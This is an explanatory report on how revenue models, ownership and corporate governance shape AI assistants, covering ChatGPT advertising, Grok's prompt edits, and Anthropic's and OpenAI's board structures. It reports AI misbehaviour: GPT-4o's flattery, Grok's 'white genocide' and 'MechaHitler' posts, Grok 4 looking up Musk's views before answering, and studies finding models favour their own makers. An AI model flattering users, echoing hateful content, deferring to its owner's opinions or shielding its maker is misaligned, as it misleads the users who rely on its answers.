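Reviewers with access to training records could look directly for the influence of revenue by checking which signals OpenAI rewarded and which results it considered before each release. Lange proposes independent review of this kind, with records of the reasons for each decision that affects users. OpenAI has not named an outside auditor in its announcements about advertising.

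### When customers pay by the token

Advertising is only one source of commercial pressure. Developers also sell flat-price subscriptions and charge businesses per token, and each arrangement could reward different model behaviour.

| Source of income | What increases profit | Behaviour a developer might be tempted to encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | More ads seen and clicked | Long conversations; answers that leave room for an ad |
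| Flat subscription | Subscribers who stay but use little computing power | Pleasing answers; short or cheaply produced ones |
| Payment per token | More tokens, or more expensive ones | Long answers; extra steps; use of larger models than necessary |

Ara Kharazian, an economist at the corporate card provider Ramp, has criticised Anthropic for the last of these. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* quotes Kharazian's view that the company's incentives are "misaligned with those of business customers". Anthropic earns more when customers buy more tokens, so it has a reason to steer them to expensive models even when cheaper ones would be faster and good enough.

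The same reasoning applies to OpenAI, which also charges businesses by usage. The argument is about incentives, and Axios reports no evidence that Claude's behaviour reflects them. Anthropic could act on them through its prices, sales staff or default model, without changing what Claude is trained to do.

Business customers are also better placed to notice when a model uses more tokens. Suppose an AI agent uses 2 million tokens to fix a software fault, at $5 per million. If a new version uses 3 million, the cost rises from $10 to $15, and a company with 10,000 such jobs a month pays an extra $50,000 a month. The company can run some of the jobs on a rival's model and compare the bills. It may still struggle to tell whether the extra tokens were wasted, since the agent might have used them to check the repair.

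When Kharazian wrote, more of the businesses that use Ramp paid for Anthropic's products than for OpenAI's (34.4% against 32.3% in April 2026). Axios had earlier reported, also from Ramp's data, that Anthropic received more than 73% of spending by first-time buyers of AI. Anthropic's customers may have thought its models were worth the price, or may not yet have looked closely at their bills.

### Whether a smaller firm would have acted alike

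A company with a few thousand users could have released a flattering model too. According to Lange, training models on human ratings leads to flattery whatever the developer's source of revenue, because raters tend to reward agreement.

OpenAI's size gave it more feedback to learn from, but this may have made it more confident in its mistake. If 52% of people in a test prefer a new model, the result could easily be chance with 100 people, but with 100,000 there is almost no doubt that users in general prefer it. The larger test measures approval much more precisely, but it is no better at showing whether the model is good for people.

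ChatGPT's size also determined how far the mistake spread. The update reached its roughly 500 million weekly users within two days. If 50 equally popular assistants had shared those users, the same mistake by one company would have affected 10 million of them. The other companies might have made the same mistake, though, if they trained their models in the same way.

Advertising depends more heavily on a large audience. At $2 per user a year, an assistant with a million users would earn $2 million, which would not pay for much of a sales operation. OpenAI's audience attracts tens of thousands of advertisers and more than 50 technology and measurement partners. A small developer could let another company sell its ads, but would have to share the revenue.

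A large audience does not give a company market power, however, if users can easily leave. ChatGPT grew to more than 1 billion weekly users after ads began, which suggests there was no mass departure. People may have stayed because they don't mind the ads, find rival assistants worse, or would lose their history by leaving.

OpenAI introduced ads at different times in different countries, which could help to separate these explanations. Ads started in the United States in February and launched in Britain, Brazil, Japan and other countries by August. OpenAI could compare how use changed in countries with ads and in those without them yet, and check whether people who left went to a rival. Its announcements don't include such a comparison.

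Competition may have pushed OpenAI towards advertising. The company expects to lose $14 billion and cannot easily raise its prices, so it has to find money elsewhere. A monopolist might have charged more for subscriptions instead, though it might also have sold ads with less fear of losing users. Either market power or pressure from rivals could explain OpenAI's decision, so it is weak evidence that concentration changed the company's behaviour.

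### A duty of loyalty to users

Lange's proposal would apply to developers of any size, because the duty comes from how a developer presents its product. An assistant designed for advice or support appears to act for its user and invites the user to rely on it. In Lange's view, this amounts to an undertaking that can bind the developer even if the terms of service deny any such obligation. The duty also covers a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months and entrusted with personal information. A company that buys tokens for a single task would have a weaker claim.

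Under a duty of loyalty, a developer may not put its own interests, or those of a third party such as an advertiser, ahead of its users' interests. A developer can breach this duty without harming anyone. Lange compares such a developer to a trustee who invests a client's money in a business from which the trustee profits. The trustee has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because the client cannot rely on a judgement made under a conflict of interest. By this standard, OpenAI could not defend itself merely by showing that ChatGPT's answers had remained good.

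The duty would still allow developers to make a profit. A developer should eliminate a conflict of interest if it can, and otherwise prevent the conflict from affecting its decisions. It could separate the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the model's behaviour, and give independent reviewers access to its training and tests. If it can neither eliminate the conflict nor prevent it from affecting decisions, it must stop the activity that creates the conflict.

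Lange admits that separation is harder here than in other professions. A client or regulator can remove a financial adviser's commission and keep the advice, because the two are distinct. In a commercial assistant, the measure of engagement is closely tied to what training optimises, and current methods cannot easily separate them. Dividing the work between two teams would achieve little if both relied on the same click data.

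Enforcement is another difficulty. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to earlier proposals to impose such duties on digital platforms. According to Lange, they doubted that the duties could overcome the conflict built into a platform's business or be enforced on such a scale, and warned that the label might displace stronger measures. In response, Lange limits the proposal to long-term relationships with assistants and presents it as a complement to regulation and competition policy. That makes it less likely to displace stronger measures, but the proposal concerns how developers organise themselves and does not set out what a wronged user could claim in court. Directors also have obligations to a company's owners, whose interests may differ from those of its users.

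Lange pairs loyalty with a duty of care, which would require developers to look for harm that builds up over months, such as growing dependence on a chatbot. Developers would have to observe users more closely to find it, which Lange acknowledges gives them more power. A company that already uses past chats to select ads could use the same records to detect harm and to select ads, unless it kept the two uses separate.

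Users' interests can also conflict with each other, a problem Lange leaves for later work. OpenAI argues that ads pay for better free access. Someone who cannot afford a subscription may prefer ads to a lower message limit, while someone who relies on ChatGPT for advice may not want advertisers involved at all. Banning ads would remove one conflict of interest, but much of the harm would fall on people who lost free access as a result.

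## Grok and instructions from an owner

A developer may act against its users' interests to earn revenue, or because its owner wants the model to express particular opinions. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is a useful test of how far one owner can go, because xAI has few business customers and several larger rivals. People use Grok through its own app or on X, Musk's social network, where it posts public replies. xAI says it wants Grok to be politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking".

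### Edits to the system prompt

In 2025 a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk publicly complained about the answer and promised to "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a long-standing concern of Musk's, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). This is the most direct evidence that Musk can redirect the model, because the answer changed to match his views after he promised to fix it.

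xAI described other changes as mistakes. In February 2025, the system prompt briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. The company blamed a former OpenAI employee who had not absorbed its culture, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts.

In the early hours of 14 May, someone edited the prompt again, and Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a reply about a baseball player's statistics that turned into a monologue about attacks on white farmers. The behaviour lasted a few hours and ended after X users objected. xAI said an employee had made an unauthorised change and bypassed its code review. Musk had made similar accusations against South Africa's leaders,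 but no public evidence shows that he ordered the edit. If xAI's explanation is true, an employee without authorisation could change what Grok told users across X.

xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. The next failure, less than two months later, tested all three promises.

In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it said that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier. xAI changed the published prompt over the 4 July weekend, PolitiFact reported. The company now instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid well-substantiated claims that were politically incorrect. Grok soon told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", according to Fortune (2025).

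Late on 7 July, a separate software update reactivated some old instructions. Grok then praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted other antisemitic remarks. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. By then the posts had drawn widespread condemnation.

To find the cause, xAI's staff tested versions of the prompt with different parts removed. They blamed three instructions: to be unafraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post being answered, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. The second and third led Grok to echo hateful threads. The fault was partly like that of the flattering GPT‑4o, since both models were too agreeable. Musk also said Grok had been too compliant with users.

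Willison pointed out that the line about offending people did not appear in any prompt xAI had published, so outsiders could not check this explanation. Some evidence supports it, though. The prompt for the next model, Grok 4, also included the published permission to be politically incorrect, but Grok 4 had no comparable outburst, so that permission alone was probably not enough to cause the earlier one. The comparison is imperfect because the underlying models differ.

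### Looking up the owner's opinion

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Users soon noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". In another user's test, it looked for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

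Willison found no instruction in the system prompt or the search tool's description to consult Musk's views. When asked whom "one" should support, Grok compared both sides at length and did not look up Musk's views. Willison's best guess was that Grok had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and that this led it to check Musk's opinion when asked for its own.

xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July, six days after the launch and after press coverage of the searches. It added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. According to The Decoder (2025), the company said that consulting Musk was not right for a truth-seeking AI. Unlike the other episodes, this one apparently required no instruction from anyone. An owner with well-known opinions may influence a model simply because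 it has learned who its owner is.

Musk has also had trouble changing Grok through its system prompt. In a 12 July post quoted by Maginative, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to correct Grok's politics that way, and blamed "too much garbage" in the underlying model. A prompt can change an answer overnight, but it works against whatever the model learned in training.

### How far the answers moved

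The New York Times tried to measure the effect of the prompts, and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how. Reporters put 41 political questions, written by the research organisation NORC, to Grok through its API and added the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. By 11 July 2025, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy.

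Social issues were an exception: The Decoder reports that Grok still leaned left on them, while heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that its answers moved further left. A business version of Grok without the prompts used on X gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

Rerunning old prompts is a good way to isolate their effect, but it misses changes in training and the posts and conversations that surround a real exchange on X. Counting the answers that changed also doesn't measure how much each one changed.

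*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) compared two versions of the model itself, Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. In each conversation, a scripted user revealed a view on abortion over several messages, asked whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda ran 50 conversations per version for each political identity. Another AI model scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), leaving out those in which Grok took no position.

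| User's identity | Grok 3 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 9.2 (strongly liberal users) | 4.7, 4.6 and 3.9 in successive answers |
| Moderately conservative | 1.9 | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 0 (only two answers) | 0.83 |

Grok 3 agreed with both liberal and conservative users, whereas Grok 4.3 agreed only with conservatives. Timoneda concludes that the newer version leans significantly more conservative. Its answers to liberals did become more conservative, but its answers to moderate conservatives became less restrictive. Grok 4.3 was also more willing to take a position with conservatives.

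The change barely shows in a simple average that counts refusals as a neutral 5, where the two versions score 5.10 and 4.72. Grok 4.3 took no position in about 85% of its answers on abortion, so even if the other 15% averaged 2, the overall score would be 4.55.

The comparison covers one topic, relies on a single AI judge and includes few answers for some groups. Timoneda did not preregister the February test. The results cannot show whether xAI intended the shift, but they suggest that a new version can change answers on a social issue, where the 2025 prompts had little success.

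Grok also tends to defend its maker. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a partiality scale where 0 means a model treats its own company like the others, and 1 means it is always favourable to its own company and always unfavourable to the rest. Models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI also played down their makers' controversies, but Finke and Casper found no such evidence for Google, Meta or Alibaba. This kind of loyalty therefore doesn't require an owner like Musk, and it doesn't seem to follow market share. They could not tell whether any developer had intended it.

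In another test, Koch and Posztos (2026, *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*) looked for favours to Musk's political allies by comparing US politicians' biographies on Wikipedia with those on Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's model. By their measure, 89% of Republicans' biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia, while Democrats' biographies barely shifted on average. However, the most liberal politicians' biographies shifted left, and Republicans' biographies did not shift significantly further right when Musk's political action committee had spent money in their races. The software that scored the texts cannot always distinguish taking a side from describing a politician's views, and Koch and Posztos do not know whether other models would write similar biographies.

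### An AI company inside SpaceX

xAI is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, and goes by the name SpaceX Super Intelligence. SpaceX sold shares to the public in 2026, but Musk kept control through shares with extra votes. Before the sale Musk had 85.1% of the voting power, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. SpaceX warned investors in its *S-1/A* that Musk would be able to decide the election of the whole board. Other shareholders can sell their shares if they dislike what Musk does with Grok, but they cannot outvote him.

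SpaceX can also afford to lose Grok's customers. Its AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025, when the Starlink satellite service brought in nearly 70% of the company's revenue. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, in a contract that either side can end with 90 days' notice. SpaceX's AI revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). At the full rate, Anthropic's payments would be about half of that. Anthropic, a rival developer, may therefore be paying Musk's AI business more than Grok's users do.

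Governments have acted on Grok mainly over images. In December 2025, xAI gave all Grok users tools to create and edit images, and some used them to undress real people. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 of the resulting images on X were child sexual abuse material. The European Commission is investigating, and an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December 2026.

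Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and the AI subsidiary in November. Virginia alleges that Musk led a strategy of using sexual content to win users, and that the company removed standard safeguards to promote a "lagging product" (The Record, *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images*, 2026). The company replied that "bad actors" had misused the tool and that it had promptly tightened its protections (Rankin, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, 2026). New Mexico has since brought a similar case that names Musk personally.

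The courts have not yet tested these allegations. If Virginia is right, xAI took the risk because it was behind its rivals, so a weak market position made its behaviour worse. Particle.news' *SpaceX Tells Investors Grok’s Loose Guardrails Create Legal Risk* reports that SpaceX has reserved about $530 million for probable legal losses, partly over such images. Anthropic's payments would cover that sum in about 13 days.

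### Whether customers left

Grok had about 117 million monthly users when SpaceX filed to go public, or roughly a fifth of X's users. Only about 1.9 million people paid for a Grok subscription, according to Social Media Today. Combined revenue from X and Grok subscriptions rose by $365 million in 2025, the year of the South Africa and MechaHitler episodes. Grok's share of that increase is not reported separately, and some subscribers may have left in protest while others joined, but there is no sign of a mass departure.

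Losing subscribers would not have cost xAI much. If a tenth of Grok's subscribers had cancelled plans worth $360 a year each, xAI would have lost about $68 million in annual revenue, or about 1% of the AI business's 2025 loss.

Businesses had little spending on Grok to withdraw. By Menlo Ventures' estimates for late 2025, xAI and all the other small developers combined received at most 4% of corporate spending on models. Willison warned in July 2025 that people building software on Grok would not want surprises like MechaHitler. xAI's rise and later fall on OpenRouter do not show whether app makers agreed, because price and quality could explain both. In September 2025, for example, xAI launched Grok 4 Fast at a fifteenth of Grok 4's price and made it free on OpenRouter for a limited time.

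Customers can also do little about Grok's public replies. Someone who prefers Claude may still see Grok's answers in a discussion on X, and would have to leave X to avoid them. Musk can therefore reach X's users through Grok without having to attract them from other chatbots.

Public embarrassment led xAI to correct Grok faster than lost sales did. xAI corrected the South Africa posts within hours, the antisemitic posts within a day and Grok's searches for Musk's views within a week. All three were easy to see and hard to defend. Grok's broader move to the right was less obvious and easier to defend. On 15 July, xAI announced that Grok should not follow Musk's beliefs, but the same day it restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect claims.

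### Control of a firm and concentration of a market

Musk's power over Grok comes from control within a firm, which the Herfindahl-Hirschman index does not measure. If five developers each have 20% of a market, the index is 2,000 whether each is run by a single owner or has independent directors who can overrule the chief executive. Musk was able to change Grok's answers even though xAI was a minor supplier to businesses.

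An owner's control over a model matters more in a concentrated market. ChatGPT has over eight times as many users in a week as Grok has in a month, so an owner with the same freedom to edit ChatGPT could reach far more people. Users in such a market would also have fewer assistants to switch to, and researchers would have fewer models to compare. The Times could recognise Grok's slant partly because ChatGPT and Gemini answered the same questions differently.

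Market concentration and an owner's control over a model need different remedies. Splitting a dominant developer into five companies would reduce each owner's reach, but each owner could still change their company's model overnight. Requiring independent approval before an owner edits a prompt would limit that power even if every company kept its market share.

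## Anthropic and OpenAI: who appoints the people in charge

Musk can outvote every other shareholder in the company that makes Grok. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to keep investors from gaining that kind of control. An independent trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, and a non-profit foundation appoints all of OpenAI's. These bodies influence Claude and ChatGPT indirectly. They choose directors, the directors choose and supervise the executives, and the executives and their staff decide how the models should behave.

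### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Financial stake | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | Yes | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote in total |
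| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by seven founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote, which also elects the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

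The founders' company has seven members, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair. A majority of the members decides how to cast the Class F votes. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that four people can therefore control those votes.

The founders' financial stake is much smaller. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies that the seven founders together own roughly 10%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they would keep all their Class F votes after doing so.

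Selling more shares to the public doesn't weaken the founders either, because the number of votes attached to their single share grows with the number of Class A shares:

Class F votes = Class A shares × 50.1 / 49.9

Suppose there are 10 billion Class A shares. The founders' share then carries about 10.04 billion votes, or 50.1% of the total. If Anthropic sells another 10 billion shares to the public, the founders' share carries about 20.08 billion votes, which is still 50.1%. An investor who owned 1 billion shares throughout would go from about 5% of the vote to 2.5%. The trust would still elect four of the seven directors, because that power does not depend on how many votes others hold.

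Class A shareholders can decide a vote only when the founders are divided. If the founders don't reach a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A proposal with 60% support among Class A shares would then pass with 60% of the total vote.

Class F disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could not replace all of their elected directors in one year. The trust would keep its majority because Class T has no expiry date.

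### Who can overrule the trust

When Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, the trust could elect only one of the company's five directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a plan to let the trust elect three, either over time or as the company raised money. The trust also receives advance notice of certain important board decisions.

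Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company and elect their own successors. In October 2026 there were four: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a security specialist; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, calling the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

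The trust can elect a majority of Anthropic's board, but its directors have at times not held a majority of the filled seats. Jay Kreps, a director the trust had elected, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the board that October. The board then had three directors elected by the trust and three others: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, an investor. Under the charter then in force, Dario Amodei could break a tie as chief executive.

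The trust also does not fully control one of its four seats. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice of a "designated" director, or its decision to remove that director without alleging misconduct. Anthropic's employees then vote. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee. The trust can therefore fill three seats by itself, one short of a majority, and needs the agreement of the committee or the employees to fill the fourth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Blocking a candidate gives them less power than choosing one would, but keeping the seat empty is enough to deny the trust a majority.

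It is less clear who could take away the trust's powers altogether. Under the charter that loops examined, turning Class T into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and large majorities of several shareholder classes. But Anthropic had not published the separate agreement that governs the trust. In 2023 the company described a failsafe that would let large enough shareholder majorities change the trust without the trustees' consent. If that provision survives and counts Class F votes, outside investors, who hold less than half the vote, could not use it against the founders' wishes. The founders could not use it alone either. For a two-thirds majority, for example, they would also need about a third of the Class A votes.

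### From the board to Claude's constitution

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trustees have no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy. They can advise the company, but their main power is to choose directors. The board appoints and supervises the executives, who are responsible for the staff who write Claude's constitution and train the model on it.

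Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, is the constitution's main author, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of it. The edition published in January 2026 also credits two of the seven founders, Chris Olah and Jared Kaplan, as contributors. The founders therefore influence Claude's objectives both as senior staff and through their votes. If they lost Class F, they could still help write the constitution unless the board removed them from their jobs.

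Management approves the constitution unless the board decides to intervene. Neither the trust nor the shareholders vote on it. Frazier also found no explicit requirement that executives defer to the board on whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold seats that the trust fills.

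Suppose the trustees wanted Claude to refuse to write business plans for tobacco companies. They could suggest the change, but executives could decline. The trustees could then replace directors, subject to the check on the designated seat, and hope the new board would order a revision. Staff would still have to write the new rule and train Claude to follow it. A founder who works on the constitution could propose the same change to colleagues in an afternoon.

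The trust is therefore better suited to replacing leaders who have lost its confidence than to deciding what Claude should say. Mowshowitz similarly sees it as a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds support that view, although Anthropic says in its filing that it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, among other fields.

### OpenAI's foundation

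OpenAI began as a non-profit and later added a commercial business, which it turned into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects.

OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has a 26% stake in the business. Microsoft had about 27% when it and OpenAI announced the new structure. The foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company under an agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general. Microsoft has no comparable power, despite its slightly larger stake.

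State attorneys general had a say because they supervise charities, and a charity controlled OpenAI's business. The California agreement covers the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can require changes to OpenAI's safety procedures and halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that directors would consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. That is stricter than the ordinary duty to balance several interests, the standard Anthropic describes in its filing.

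These powers concern safety more than the wider content of the Model Spec. The committee could stop a model that helps people make weapons, but its power to object to one that gives vague shopping advice because this helps sell advertisements is less obvious. Before a release, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Sam Altman or someone Altman designates then decides whether the model is safe enough, and that decision stands unless the committee steps in.

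Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, so dismissing that board would mean dismissing themselves. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people in both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Aprill still considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly to hand out grants.

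OpenAI has tried to create some separation between its foundation's board and its commercial board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano to its board. He is an AI alignment researcher who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. Christiano can attend meetings of the commercial board but has no vote there.

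OpenAI's foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's trust, because it appoints every director and has a committee that can stop a release. Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the board they help choose. It is hard to say whether formal power or independence matters more until one of these bodies opposes its company's management on something important.

OpenAI's earlier board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees threatened to leave, investors put pressure on the board, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him then left. The episode shows that a board with the legal right to remove a chief executive can still be unable to make the removal last when staff are ready to leave. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown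 in trust, not a dispute over AI safety, so it remains unclear how a board would fare in such a dispute.

Anthropic's trust could face the same difficulty. If its directors dismissed Dario Amodei, the other founders would still control most shareholder votes, and employees could threaten to resign. The employees' formal vote on the designated director might settle some disputes before they reached that point, but it could also strengthen whichever side the staff already supported.

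### Protection from investors and from everyone else

The case for these structures is that investors might push a company to put profit ahead of its mission. Suppose Anthropic's directors delayed a model by three months because they doubted its safety, and the delay cost $5 billion in sales. Anthropic's Class A shareholders could not vote the directors out, as shareholders at an ordinary company could. The company's legal form also gives directors some protection against being sued for weighing safety against profit. The same protection would apply if they turned down a profitable change to Claude's behaviour, such as making it more flattering.

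But the directors would be just as secure if they made a bad decision. Shareholders could not remove them for releasing a model too early, or for writing the founders' personal views into Claude's constitution. Anthropic tells buyers of Class A shares that they generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote". Users have no vote and can only stop using Claude.

Insulation from investors is valuable only if the people it protects have better aims than the investors do, and if someone can remove them when they don't. Anthropic's structure meets the second condition in part. Its founders cannot appoint four of its seven directors, whereas Musk can decide the election of SpaceX's whole board. The structure is weaker on disclosure. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, calls the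 trust opaque. Aprill similarly complains that AI companies in general don't have to publish much about how they govern themselves. Outsiders cannot remove the trustees, but they could judge them better if they knew what the trustees had asked for and what the company had refused.

Anthropic's lead in the market may have helped the founders obtain their extra votes. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* cites people familiar with the plan, who said the company was asking its shareholders to approve the new class. Investors who want to own part of a leading developer have few options, so they may accept terms they would refuse elsewhere.

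The wider evidence only weakly supports that explanation. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Many of these companies do not dominate a market. Ritter also found that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Strong companies may be able to demand multiple share classes, but investors evidently have financial reasons to accept founder control even in competitive markets.

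### Debts, suppliers and rivals

Shareholders who cannot outvote the founders can sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise the large sums it will need. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report $417 billion in future leases for computing power and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so $800 billion is about 12 years of revenue at that rate.

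Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed, by Mowshowitz's count. It expected to keep another $117 billion from selling shares, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Together these sums would cover less than a third of the commitments, and the rest has to come from customers, lenders or new investors. Staff can understand that Claude must sell well even if no trustee demands higher profits.

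Some suppliers have several kinds of influence over Anthropic. Broadcom supplies it with computing equipment, offers to lend it money to pay for using that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November. Google sells Anthropic computing power, competes with it through Gemini, and bought about $10 billion of its shares at the same time as Broadcom. Google's purchase reduced the further financing Anthropic could request from it under an earlier agreement, from $20 billion to $10 billion.

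Partners such as Google can't elect directors with non-voting shares, but they can still influence Anthropic through contracts. A supplier that wanted a change at Anthropic could offer better terms in return, or refuse to renew a lease when chips were scarce. Anthropic can resist more easily if it has other suppliers. Its suppliers also have reason not to push too hard, because they lose money if Anthropic fails. They are more likely to want faster growth than a particular rule in Claude's constitution, though a need for growth can also affect the constitution. Customers can apply pressure too, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude.

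Anthropic's filing includes warnings about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI. But in Mowshowitz's reading, the company also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up the development of better AI. It is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants other measures that control the pace of development to apply to the whole industry. Directors who are protected from shareholder pressure might still decide that slowing down alone is too risky for the company.

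## Whether competition makes models serve their users: a theorem and an experiment

Competition may lead a company to make its model more useful to customers or merely more appealing to them, and there are theories to support each outcome. An older result in economics describes how a company treats its customers when it is less worried about losing them.

### Quality for the marginal customer

In 1975, the economist Michael Spence showed that a firm with market power sets the quality of its product for its marginal customer, the one only just willing to buy. Suppose 100 people subscribe to an assistant at the same price. A change that makes the assistant more truthful would be worth $5 a month to the average subscriber but only $2 to the marginal one, and it would cost the company $300 a month. If the company made the change and raised its price by $2, it would keep all its subscribers but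 earn only $200 more a month. That is less than the change costs, so the company doesn't make it, even though it would be worth $500 a month to subscribers.

The company could raise the price by more than $2 and lose some subscribers. For a small change, it would gain little by doing so, because a profit-maximising company has already set its price where a further increase loses as much as it earns.

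The company can also err in the other direction. Suppose flattery is worth $4 to the marginal subscriber and $1 to the average one, and again costs $300. The company can raise its price by $4 and collect $400 more, so it adds a feature worth only $100 to its users in total. People who have used an assistant for months are unlikely to be marginal, since they would lose their history by leaving, so the company has the least reason to consider their wishes even though they depend on it most.

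A rival could serve the neglected users. If 50 subscribers value truthfulness at $8 and 50 at $2, a rival could offer the first group a more truthful assistant for an extra $7 each and collect $350, which is more than the change costs. But the original company could do the same by selling two versions, so the problem comes partly from charging one price for one product. The problem is worse on a free plan, where there is no price to raise and an improvement earns money only if it keeps people using the assistant or sells more advertising.

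### Biases that cancel out

Spence's firm cares only about the profit from its own sales. A developer may also gain from what people do with its model's answers, for example if they buy an advertiser's product or vote for its owner's candidate. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove that competition can protect users even if every developer is biased in this way. Their theorem requires that some weighted average of the developers' goals comes close to the user's goal:

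user's goal ≈ w₁ × (developer 1's goal) + … + wₖ × (developer k's goal) + constant

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the developers' goals. The error, ε, is the largest gap between the two sides across all actions the user might take and situations they might face.

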